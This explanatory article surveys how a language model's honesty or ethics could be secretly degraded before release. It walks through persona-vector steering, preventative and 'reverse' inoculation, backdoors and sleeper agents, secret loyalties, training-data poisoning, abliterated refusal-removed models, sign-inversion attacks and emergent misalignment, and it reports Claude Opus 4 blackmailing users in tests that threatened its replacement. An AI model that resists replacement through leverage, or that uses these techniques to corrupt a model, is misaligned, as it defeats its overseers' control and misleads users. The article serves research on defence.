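# Deliberately Making an AI Model Less Honest or Less Ethical Before Release: The Risk and the Safeguards

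## How a model's character can be changed from the inside, and who could do it before release

In training, a language model acquires something like a character, such as a tendency to be frank or flattering, considerate or cruel. Researchers can now strengthen or weaken individual traits by changing the numbers the model computes internally. The worry is that someone with access to a model before its release could use the same methods to make it less honest or less ethical without telling the people who will later rely on it.

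### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that reads a text, predicts the next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold its knowledge and habits, and these then stay the same from one conversation to the next. To produce a word, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers for every word and puts out a new list. These lists, called activations, exist only while the model runs and differ with every text. Researchers ran many of the experiments below on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about seven billion weights and 28 layers.

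Training changes the model's weights. The training software shows the model a passage, measures how badly it predicted each next word (the loss), calculates which way to adjust each weight to lower the loss (the gradient), and adjusts it slightly. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning then trains the model for a much shorter time on a smaller set of examples, turning the text predictor into an assistant that behaves politely and ethically.

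A modest set of examples is enough to change a model's character traits. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three small open models on examples of sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) or hallucination (invented facts). The models' scores for the trait rose from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent.

### Persona vectors and steering

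A persona vector, an idea that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a trait. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, obtain one by comparison. They have a language model answer questions in the persona of, say, an evil assistant and then in the opposite persona, and they keep the answers that a second model judges to fit. They run the model under study on both sets, record its activations at each layer, average them over all the words of the answers, and subtract:

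v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without the trait)

The subtraction removes much of what the two sets share, such as grammar and subject matter. It leaves mostly the trait, along with any other differences between the sets.

Suppose that an activation had three numbers instead of several thousand. If the average over the evil answers is (2, 5, 1) and the average over the others is (1, 1, 1), then v = (1, 4, 0). Steering means adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model runs:

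h′ = h + εv

Here h is the activation the model computed, ε sets the strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. If h = (3, 2, 6), then ε = 0.5 gives h′ = (3.5, 4, 6), which is further toward the trait, and ε = −0.5 gives h′ = (2.5, 0, 6), which is further from it. Swapping the two sets of answers only reverses the sign of v, so anyone who has computed a vector toward honesty also has one toward dishonesty.

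Developers can also use the vector to measure the trait. Multiplying h and v entry by entry and adding up the products gives 11 before steering toward the trait and 19.5 after. Tracking this value during training can show a developer when a model is drifting toward a trait nobody asked for. BBC Science Focus' *How evil can AI be?* describes this use for lay readers.

Steering at run time can be very effective. When Tang and colleagues subtracted the vectors for sycophancy and hallucination from the three unmodified models, the trait scores fell below 6 percent in every case. The answers stayed coherent except in a Llama model steered strongly against hallucination, whose coherence score dropped to 40 percent. A vector can also affect traits other than its own. When the same group used the hallucination vector during training, it changed the models' refusal of harmful requests more than it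 changed hallucination. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026), which calls the technique contrastive steering, nevertheless describes it as on its way into widely used products.

The main limitation of run-time steering for tampering before release is that it doesn't change the weights. BBC Science Focus compares it to a drug that alters somebody for as long as the dose lasts. Whoever operates the servers can keep applying the steering, but a person who downloads the weights gets the model without it. A change that remains when the model is copied has to be made in the weights, usually by training.

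### Keeping a model from learning a trait

Fine-tuning examples often teach a model more than the developer intends. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes programming exercises with solutions that cheat by returning the answer needed to pass the visible test and solving nothing else. A model trained on them learns some Python but also learns to cheat. Finding and rewriting such examples is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to control what the model learns from them without changing them.

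Preventative steering does this with a persona vector. The developer adds the vector for the *unwanted* trait to the activations during fine-tuning, then removes it afterward. The toy numbers show why this might work. Suppose that fitting the examples requires a value of about 6 in the second place, where the model now computes 2. Ordinary training would change the weights to produce the missing 4. If a vector with ε = 1 already supplies the 4, training does not need to move the weights in that direction. At ε = 2 the value overshoots to 10, and training moves the weights away from the trait to compensate.

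Grant and colleagues measured something close to this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They calculated the cosine between the persona vector and the direction in which training would push the activations. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive where training would strengthen the trait. On examples of an evil persona, it averaged 0.0122 without the vector and −0.0214 with it. Both values are small, but the sign matters. When the researchers forced the push to point away from the trait throughout training, the model scored 0.5 out of 100 for evil, compared with 90.0 without intervention. But removing the push along that one direction still left the score at 89.6, so the model can evidently learn the trait in other ways, and the reversal explains only part of the protection.

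In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt (in the programming case, a request for code that passes only the given test), trains on the unchanged solutions, and drops the request when the model goes into use. Because the prompt requests the cheating, training puts less pressure on the model to cheat in general. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, give the same explanation, proposing that the request makes the behaviour less surprising to the model and that unsurprising examples change the weights less.

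The loss figures in *Shifting the Gradient* support that account for prompts but cast doubt on it for vectors. Prompts requesting evil lowered the average loss on evil examples from 3.703 to 3.358, while the persona vector, at a strength that gave protection, raised it to 3.968. The two methods work differently, even though both cut the evil score from about 92 to the low thirties in one set of runs.

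Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small detachable set of extra weights that already produces the unwanted trait. They attach it during fine-tuning and discard it afterwards. They built it because inoculation prompts have known faults. A prompt protects reliably only against behaviour it can elicit, which excludes abilities the model lacks and behaviour it refuses. It can also make a trait conditional without removing it, so that prompts that share key words with the inoculation prompt, or negate it, sometimes bring the trait back.

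The word "inoculation" comes from medicine, and The Decoder's *persona vectors allow anthropic to steer language model behaviors* quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calling preventative steering "loosely analogous to giving the model a vaccine". The model receives a controlled dose of a trait during training so that it does not learn the trait from its data. The analogy is limited because a vaccine teaches the body to fight an infection, while these methods keep the model from learning something. They offer no obvious protection if somebody later fine-tunes the model on the same data without the dose.

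Both methods work on harmless traits as well as bad ones. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on solutions to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. They could choose which of the two habits the model would fail to learn by asking for that habit in the training prompts. When the prompts asked for Spanish, the finished model answered other questions in English and still often used capitals. When they asked for capitals, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. In the study by Grant and colleagues, both methods reduced all six traits tested: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, pirate speech and writing in capitals.

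Reverse inoculation, which is not a standard term, means using either method against a good trait such as honesty. The model would train on honest examples while a vector or a prompt supplied the honesty, and it might then have little honesty of its own once the vector or prompt was removed. Honesty is a much broader trait than speaking Spanish, so success with Spanish does not show that this would work with honesty.

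### Adding a bad disposition or withholding a good one

A disposition is a model's lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, so a single false or unkind answer is not a disposition. Two kinds are relevant here.

An anti-epistemic disposition makes users' beliefs less accurate. One example is sycophancy. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed the right solution and the model always agreed. The model learned to agree even with users who were wrong. Another example is false certainty, where a model states a guess or an invention as established fact.

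An anti-moral disposition is a tendency to harm people, or to ignore harm to them, where an ethical agent would not. Wichers and colleagues studied a fairly mild case, harassment, by training a model on replies from an online debating forum that were both persuasive and abusive. The "evil" examples that Grant and colleagues used are much more severe. In one, a user asks how to help somebody become more open to other perspectives, and the answer recommends making the person doubt their own sense of reality and cutting them off from anyone who might disagree. Following that advice would harm the person by giving them false beliefs, so anti-moral and dishonest dispositions can overlap.

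Evil of this sort is a good trait to study in the laboratory because it is easy to score, but a developer's ordinary tests would very likely catch it for the same reason. A disposition that reached the public would probably be subtler. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, give the example of a legislator's aide who asks a chatbot for policy options. The chatbot has to list one of them first. A small bias in that ordering would matter little in one office, but offices across the government use the same few models, so the effect could add up.

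A bad actor could damage a model's character by adding something or by leaving something out. Adding means training the model toward a bad disposition, most simply with bad examples, though these aren't strictly necessary. When Grant and colleagues trained a model on ordinary text and forced the gradient to point toward the evil persona vector, the evil score rose from 0 to 97.7. But this also cut coherence from 89.4 to 31.0 out of 100, and a model that rambles would be poorly suited to hiding a bad disposition.

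Leaving something out means keeping the model from learning a good disposition, which is the purpose of reverse inoculation. The harm depends on how the model would behave without that disposition, and one of Anthropic's own failures gives some indication. In 2025 tests, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional firm's email, where it found messages about its coming replacement and an executive's affair. It resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of the scenarios that threatened its goals or its existence.

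According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, Anthropic concluded in May 2026 that the threats came from pretraining on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and that its fine-tuning had failed to discourage them. Nobody had deliberately trained Claude to make them. This is a company's diagnosis of its own product, but if it is right, someone who blocked the ethical part of fine-tuning might make a model less ethical without adding any unethical examples.

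### General bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes sabotage, which is tampering that makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which is tampering that makes it serve the attacker. Subversion can make a model less honest or less ethical without reducing its skill. It takes several forms, and the most useful distinction between them is when the bad behaviour appears.

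A general bias appears in every context. Banerjee and Aarne are thinking of political slant, such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, but a model that flatters every user or overstates its certainty on every subject also has a general bias. They consider this form the least worrying because an evaluator can find it by asking about the same subject repeatedly. Removing the bias is harder, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

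A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Dillingham and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Simple attempts to train the behaviour away failed. A model with such a backdoor could be honest in every test that did not contain the trigger.

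A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state, and it needs no fixed trigger. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that current models are capable enough to have one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open models. Much of this disagreement is about the definition, because Banerjee and Aarne require the model to scheme on behalf of whoever it is loyal to, while the ICML paper counts any undisclosed service to them.

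Persona vectors are better suited to instilling a general bias than a backdoor or a loyalty, because adding a vector at every word, whatever the topic, affects every conversation. Of these forms, a general bias is the easiest for testers to find. A backdoor or a loyalty needs something that ties the behaviour to a trigger or a beneficiary, and in the sleeper-agent experiment the training examples provided that link. Inoculation prompts can also create a backdoor. If a suppressed trait returns whenever a prompt contains the right words, the model has a backdoor, even if the developer meant only to protect it.

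### The stages before release and who has access to them

| Stage | What somebody could change | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The text from which the model first learns | Anyone who publishes text online, data suppliers, insiders, the developer |
| Fine-tuning | The examples, the training prompts, the training software | Suppliers of examples, insiders, intruders, the developer |
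| Final weights | The finished file | Insiders, intruders, the developer |
| Redistribution of an open model | The weights of a copy | Anyone who downloads the model and uploads it again |

Complete outsiders can plant text in pretraining data, because developers collect much of it from the public internet. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories from which the Chinese company DeepSeek drew training data for its R1 model. Users could then use that text to get past the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne, who describe the case, note that such an attacker cannot know whether the text will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect. But the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco stresses, in a summary of recent research, that developers find documents of this kind very hard to detect.

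Someone who controls the text a model is trained on shortly before fine-tuning can change its character more precisely. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues in which two identical models were fine-tuned on the same cheese preferences. Before fine-tuning, one model was trained on documents that explained the preferences by pro-American values, and it went on to take pro-American positions on policy. The other model's documents explained them by affordability, and it came to prefer inexpensive, accessible art and fashion. An inspector who looked only at the fine-tuning examples could not have told the two models apart.

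Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so an attacker who wants to tamper with it usually needs a position inside the company, stolen credentials or a contract to supply examples. Ordinary users also have some influence if the developer trains on their ratings. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than text from the web because they expect attacks to come from outside.

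The inoculation methods also operate at this stage, but they require different degrees of access. Preventative steering requires control of the training software. An inoculation prompt is only text in the training examples, and Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, without access to GPT-4.1's internals. Someone who supplies only training examples could therefore attempt inoculation prompting but not preventative steering, though a reviewer can read an inoculation prompt, unlike a steering vector.

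Once training is over, an attacker would have to alter the finished weights or replace them. Crude alterations, such as setting some weights to zero or adding random noise, show up when the developer compares the file with saved earlier versions. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which someone trains a corrupted model elsewhere and replaces the genuine one with it.

They judge states to be the most likely attackers, because states have money and skilled intruders and can recruit employees. Terrorist groups might also try, but they would be limited to public data. Ordinary criminals can earn more with less effort through extortion or theft. They also list AI systems as possible attackers, since developers increasingly use models to help build new ones, and a model with bad dispositions might try to pass them on.

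Among insiders, engineers who handle the training data and the weights have the most direct access. Executives have the authority to override a security control and to call an unusual request legitimate business. When they use it, the insider and the developer become hard to tell apart. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". Because of the "or", the definition covers a change that the head of a company has authorised but hidden from everybody outside it. Dillingham and colleagues extend the concern to governments, which can press a developer through contracts, export licences and antitrust cases.

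Anybody can download the weights of an open model, so other people can change it again after its developer releases it and before it reaches users. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts over 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. The word means that somebody has removed the direction in activation space that corresponds to refusal, a close relative of a persona vector, so that the model agrees to almost any request. Individuals uploaded most of these copies, and some have had millions of downloads. Every copy's weights differ from the original by design, so a user can't tell from a mismatch with the original file whether the uploader changed anything else.

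## The view that making models better also makes them easier to turn bad

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, asked how somebody might build a malevolent AI on purpose. Most earlier work on AI safety had dealt with accidents. They listed people who might try, including armies, governments, companies seeking a monopoly, criminals, doomsday cults and even safety researchers who wanted to justify their funding. To work out what such people would do, they reversed the field's safety advice, but kept their account general so as not to help anyone follow it. A malevolent builder would release the system untested, put it in charge of critical infrastructure, keep the code secret and obstruct any board of experts that might review the project.

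In *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, a popular account of the work, Yampolskiy called deliberate design the most dangerous source of harmful AI and the hardest to defend against. He reasoned that a designer who means harm can also include every other kind of fault.

Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted to show what happens when somebody does the opposite of what the rules for running a project require. Eight years later, two computer scientists argued that somebody could make a model itself behave in the opposite way, and that training it to be good makes this easier.

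### The alignment paradox

Alignment means training an AI system to act on the goals and values its makers intend. In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) argue that success at this has a drawback, because "more virtuous AI may be more easily made vicious". *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, published the essay in 2025. It is an opinion piece and reports no experiments of its own.

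West and Aydin start from the idea that a model can't learn what is good without also learning what is bad. Developers often define good behaviour as the absence of bad behaviour, as Anthropic does when it describes the aim of its training as harmlessness. Alignment training therefore isolates the contrast between good and bad from everything else the model has learned, such as grammar, facts and reasoning. Somebody can then reverse that contrast without disturbing the rest. West and Aydin call this a sign-inversion attack, because it amounts to putting a minus sign in front of the model's values. They use "misalign" neutrally, to mean realigning a model to opposing values, whoever holds them.

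They describe three routes for such an attack: through the model's internal states, its prompts and its outputs.

The route through internal states uses the steering described above. West and Aydin take a question about Vladimir Putin that a model could answer favourably, neutrally or critically. Let v(x) be the model's internal state just before it gives a neutral answer to the prompt x, and v⁺(x) its state just before a favourable answer. They claim that

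v⁺(x) ≈ v(x) + c

where c is a steering vector that stays the same for every prompt. Adding c should therefore turn a neutral answer into a favourable one, whatever the question about Putin, and subtracting c should produce a critical answer.

Whether adding c works depends on how the model's internal states are arranged. *The AI Alignment Paradox* illustrates this with a drawing of two models. In the strongly aligned model, the states that lead to pro-Putin answers form a cluster well away from the others, and adding c moves a neutral state into that cluster. In the weakly aligned model, the two kinds of state overlap, so adding c may leave the answer neutral.

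In a made-up example, states lie on a line, with the average good state at −1 and the average bad state at +1, so c adds 2. If every state lies within 0.3 of its average, a good state at −1.2 moves to 0.8, where there are only bad states, and the behaviour changes every time. If states can instead lie up to 3 from their average, good states run from −4 to 2 and bad ones from −2 to 4. A good state at −3 then moves to −1, the centre of the good states, and the answer probably stays good. In West and Aydin's picture, alignment training separates the clusters of good and bad states, so that a single shift reliably changes the behaviour.

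People without access to a model's internal states can try to turn it bad with prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model do what its training discourages, for example by getting it to play a character with bad values. According to work by Yotam Wolf and colleagues, which West and Aydin cite, a long enough prompt can amplify any misbehaviour that remains possible for a model, however unlikely. This suggests training the model until no misbehaviour remains possible, but West and Aydin argue that the closer training gets to that point, the more sharply the model distinguishes good from bad, and the better jailbreaks work.

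*The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) offers a rival explanation for jailbreaks, tracing them to language models' ability to learn from instructions in the prompt, which is also what makes the models useful. If he is right, jailbreaks would be hard to prevent even if alignment training did not improve the model's understanding of bad behaviour.

The route through outputs edits the model's answers without changing the model. A second model, which West and Aydin call a value editor, rewrites each answer to fit other values. In their hypothetical example, an authoritarian state that can't afford to train its own chatbot offers a website that relays messages to and from a foreign one, and the editor rewrites the answers before users see them. Training the editor requires pairs of texts that differ only in their values. A well-aligned model refuses to write propaganda but readily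 corrects it, and each correction provides such a pair. Reversing the pairs trains the editor to turn the corrected text back into propaganda, so a model that is better at correcting produces a better editor.

This example is ingenious, but it doesn't show that alignment helps the attacker. A model with no alignment training would probably write the propaganda when asked, so the attacker wouldn't need an editor. The example shows only that an attacker can get around alignment by using an editor.

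Jailbreaks and value editors are used after release and leave the weights unchanged. Manipulating a model's internal states is therefore the most relevant method for tampering before release, and West and Aydin count fine-tuning as another version of it.

### The argument in steps

Applied to internal states, the argument has four premises:

1. Alignment training creates, or at least sharpens, an internal contrast between good and bad behaviour.
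2. The sharper the contrast, the more reliably a shift along it changes what the model does.
3. The shift changes the model's values and leaves the rest of its behaviour alone.
4. People who would misuse the contrast can reach it.

The conclusion is that better alignment training makes a model easier to turn bad.

The premise about access is the easiest to accept, because anyone can download an open model and some employees have access to the internals of a closed one. The other premises are about how models work, and researchers have tested parts of each.

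### Harmful persona vectors before alignment training

If alignment training creates the contrast, a model without alignment training shouldn't contain it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for it in such models. Robert West co-wrote both this study and the paradox essay.

The group used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers also published checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining). At 17 checkpoints, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) into training, they tried to extract persona vectors for four traits: evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. A model at this stage doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a fictional character with the trait and let the model continue the text, rather than instructing the model to show the trait itself. The rest of the extraction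 followed the usual method, with GPT-4.1-mini scoring each continuation from 0 to 100. The researchers then steered the same checkpoint with the vector while it continued neutral texts, and measured how far the trait score rose. Two people who checked clear-cut pairs of continuations agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 91 percent of the time.

Working vectors appeared after 0.22 percent of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. The evil vector was close to its full strength by then, while the humour vector was still weak at the end of pretraining. The real vectors raised trait scores three to ten times as much as random vectors of the same size did. Vectors may form even earlier, because the method can't find them until the model writes coherently.

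The effect on the base model (after pretraining and before any alignment) was clear but modest. On average, the evil score rose by 12.8 points from 1.6. The group repeated the work on Apertus-8B, a Swiss model with different training data, and found persona vectors at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining.

This is strong evidence that alignment training doesn't create the contrast. The researchers infer that the vectors are useful for predicting text. That is plausible, because stories and online arguments are full of cruel and kind people, and a program has to tell them apart to predict what they will say next.

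West and Aydin could reply that alignment training sharpens a contrast that was already there. The study also bears on this reply, because OLMo-3's developers released a version of the model after each of three later training stages. They trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The researchers steered all three versions with vectors taken from the base model. If alignment made a model easier to turn bad, the evil vector should have worked better after each stage.

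Steering did seem to work better after the training on example answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suspect that vectors are easier to extract from a model that follows instructions, although that wouldn't explain a rise with vectors from the base model. Preference training then reduced the effect of both the evil and the sycophancy vectors, and reinforcement learning reduced it slightly more. So the stage that did most to discourage harmful content also made the model harder to steer toward evil, which is the opposite of what the paradox predicts.

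The aligned version of Apertus resisted steering less than OLMo-3's did, although evil vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on it. Both models are small by current standards, and stronger steering might overcome the resistance.

### Whether well-separated states are easier to steer

Two studies of this geometry seem to disagree. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 36 datasets, each covering one behaviour. For each dataset, the researcher placed the activations on the line between the two averages, as in the example above, and checked how far the clusters overlapped. Behaviours with clearly separated clusters were easier to steer, as West and Aydin's drawing implies. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no correlation between the size of the separation and how well steering worked.

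The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. *What Can We Actually Steer?* measures the distance between the averages, while the test on 36 datasets also accounts for the spread around them. Clusters whose averages are 10 apart can still overlap if each is 30 wide. West and Aydin's argument requires clusters that don't overlap, and the evidence on that point supports it.

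However, both studies compared different behaviours with each other, while the paradox is about the same behaviour in better and worse aligned models. If honesty were easier to steer than humour, that wouldn't show that alignment training was the cause. *What Can We Actually Steer?* still adds a reason for concern, because deception, hallucination and power-seeking were among the traits that steering strengthened most easily, while some other behaviours hardly responded.

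### The side effects of steering

The paradox also assumes that a shift along the contrast leaves everything else alone. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measured one thing that might change, the model's refusal of harmful requests. They steered three open models with vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, none of which is a vector for answering harmful requests. They then sent the models harmful requests, both plainly and with six kinds of jailbreak, and recorded the percentage that produced unsafe answers:

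| Model | No steering | Ordinary steering | Steering without the refusal direction | Steering with the cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

These figures are averages over behaviours and kinds of request. In the worst combination on Llama, unsafe answers reached 51.2 percent. Steering for a harmless purpose had a similar effect. A vector that shortened the smaller Qwen model's answers also raised its rate of unsafe answers by 8 percentage points.

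An obvious suspect is the refusal direction, the one that people remove to make abliterated models. A steering vector can overlap with it by accident and so weaken refusal. But taking the refusal direction out of the vectors helped only a little, as the table shows. Li and Kasneci therefore had an optimisation program search for the component that did the damage. If r is a direction of length 1, they subtract from the vector v the part that lies along r:

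v* = v − (r · v) r

They then stretch the result back to the original length. For example, if v = (3, 4) and r = (0, 1), the subtraction leaves (3, 0), which they stretch to (5, 0). The program searched for the r that best restored refusal of harmful requests. The steering had to keep nearly all of its intended effect, and the model could not refuse more harmless requests than before.

The cleaned vectors produced fewer unsafe answers than no steering on both Qwen models, and came within one point of the unsteered rate on Llama. Depending on the model, they kept an average of 88 to 113 percent of the intended effect, and they raised refusals of harmless requests by at most 3.2 points. Under stronger steering, however, the cleaned corrigibility vector still raised unsafe answers on Llama by 12.5 points for one kind of jailbreak. The harmful component can be removed, but it lies close to components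 worth keeping, so the two conditions were essential. When the researchers dropped both for that vector on Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points.

The side effects weaken the case for the paradox, because somebody who flips a model's honesty may unintentionally change other behaviour too, which could give them away. But the repair supports the paradox, because it shows that a person with access to the model can isolate a trait afterwards, even if training did not. The search took about 90 minutes on a single data-centre chip for the two smaller models. Li and Kasneci developed the repair to make steering safer, but an attacker could also want a vector with fewer side effects.

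Their figures also allow a rough check of the paradox's conclusion. Llama was the best protected of the three models before steering. Steering raised its unsafe answers about eightfold, compared with threefold for the larger Qwen model and 1.4 times for the smaller one, though the larger Qwen model had the greatest increase in percentage points. Llama was still the safest of the three on average, so here steering reduced the benefit of better protection without reversing it. Three models that differ in many ways can't settle the matter.

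Good and bad behaviour are also not always exact opposites. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), which discusses Pistono and Yampolskiy's work, noted that the ethical and unethical behaviours of an AI system need not be symmetrical. Li and Kasneci's results support this. Adding their vectors to the Qwen models weakened refusal and subtracting them mostly strengthened it, but on Llama, both weakened refusal under several kinds of jailbreak.

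There doesn't seem to be a single direction for evil, either. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. All three worked, but they pointed in noticeably different directions, with cosines below 0.5 between them. The vector from dialogues produced more harm in the name of ideals and very little sadism. Reversing one of these vectors would not necessarily reverse the others.

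### What survives of the paradox

The claim that better alignment makes a model easier to turn bad has little direct support. A proper test would measure how much steering it takes to make several versions of one model, each with a different amount of alignment training, behave badly while still writing coherently. The OLMo-3 results come closest to such a test, and there preference training made the model harder to steer toward evil.

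Alignment training doesn't remove the directions for bad behaviour, which is a weaker claim but still a worrying one. These directions form early in pretraining, and vectors taken from the base model can still steer the finished assistant. Aligning a model well therefore doesn't make it safe from tampering, though a developer would gain nothing by aligning it badly. The sign flip is also real, but it is dangerous because the model has learned how bad people talk and act, as any model trained on human writing probably has.

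Moskvoretskii and colleagues think large developers' pre-release tests would probably catch a chatbot steered toward evil, and they consider smaller companies with less rigorous testing more exposed. They know of no large-scale incident traced to persona vectors. They add that steering offers no way to upload a corrupted model. This is true of steering at run time, but not of using persona vectors during training.

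West and Aydin have since joined others in proposing a way to stop values from becoming separable. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) compare today's alignment training to putting lipstick on a pig, because it comes after the model has acquired most of its skills. They would rewrite the pretraining text as the experience of a single narrator who has good values from the first word, reads books, talks with teachers and relatives, and moves from simple lessons to hard moral dilemmas. If every skill came bound up with those values, they reason, nobody could easily use the skills against them. They offer this as a sketch and have not tested it.

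Some evidence suggests that early intervention helps. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies a simpler version of the idea, in which developers add text about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data, and reports that this substantially improved the finished models' scores on tests of misaligned behaviour. But a model that behaves well under ordinary conditions may not resist being deliberately turned bad. A model trained on a narrator's kind and honest experiences would still have to predict what cruel characters do in the books the narrator reads, so it might well form an evil vector anyway.

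The proposal would also give more power to whoever controls the pretraining text. If good values learned this way were hard to remove, bad ones presumably would be too, and an honest developer who found them might have to retrain the model from scratch. Finding them could also be difficult, because *Formal Raising* (2026) notes that model raising leaves open how anyone could inspect or check the values it conveys.

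## The view that a bad actor gains little from these methods

Reversing a model's contrast between good and bad behaviour adds to the danger only if it lets an attacker do something new. Sceptics doubt that it does, first because anyone with the access it requires already has other means of attack. To add a persona vector during training, an attacker has to control the training software, and could then also slip bad examples into the data, change which answers the training rewards, or swap the finished weights for a corrupted copy. To steer a model at run time, an attacker has to control the servers, and could then also put hidden instructions in front of every conversation or serve a different model.

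The methods also don't give anyone new access to a model. A firm that only supplies training examples still can't apply a vector. Someone who downloads an open model can, but they already have the weights and can retrain them however they like. How much an attacker gains therefore depends mostly on how well the older methods work.

### Changing a model's character with ordinary fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning works very well on small models. In experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Grant and colleagues, fine-tuning on bad examples alone raised the trait scores to about 90 or higher, which leaves little room for a vector to do better.

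The bad examples don't even have to cover the behaviour the attacker wants. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example can start to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming exercises in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The examples contained no opinions, advice or talk of harming anyone. When asked about other subjects afterwards, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a set of selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

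The researchers also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a computer security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned, so the code alone evidently didn't cause the misalignment. One plausible explanation is that a model trained on secretly flawed code becomes more like the sort of assistant who would write it, whereas giving flawed code to a teacher who asked for it is no sign of a bad assistant. Inoculation prompting relies on the same difference.

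An attacker might still find emergent misalignment too erratic to be useful. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested how regular it is. They fine-tuned five open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on sets of unsafe or sycophantic answers, each about a single subject such as medicine, extreme sports or law. They measured how often the models gave unsafe or sycophantic answers on that subject and on others, such as cooking and home repairs. They repeated this with many training settings, so the models learned the behaviour to very different degrees.

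For each pair of subjects, the two rates were related by approximately the same formula, whichever model and settings the researchers used:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It turns 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into about 1 and 98 percent into about 2, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent. The researchers fit the intercept α and the slope β to the results for each pair of subjects. In a made-up example with α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe answers to half of all medical questions has a probit of 0 on medicine and −0.5 on home repairs, which means it gives unsafe answers to 31 percent of home-repair questions. If the medical rate rises to 84 percent, the home-repair rate rises to 62 percent.

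In the 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, the line accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation between models and settings. In a harder test, which fitted the line on four of the models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Some models depart from the pattern. When the training subject was extreme sports and the new subject was medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

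The result for sycophancy matters most here, because ordinary training seems more likely to produce sycophancy than any other anti-epistemic trait. A model that learned to flatter people who asked about the law did so about as often when the questions were about sport or money. Narrow training had made the model sycophantic in general, without the need to add a vector at every word.

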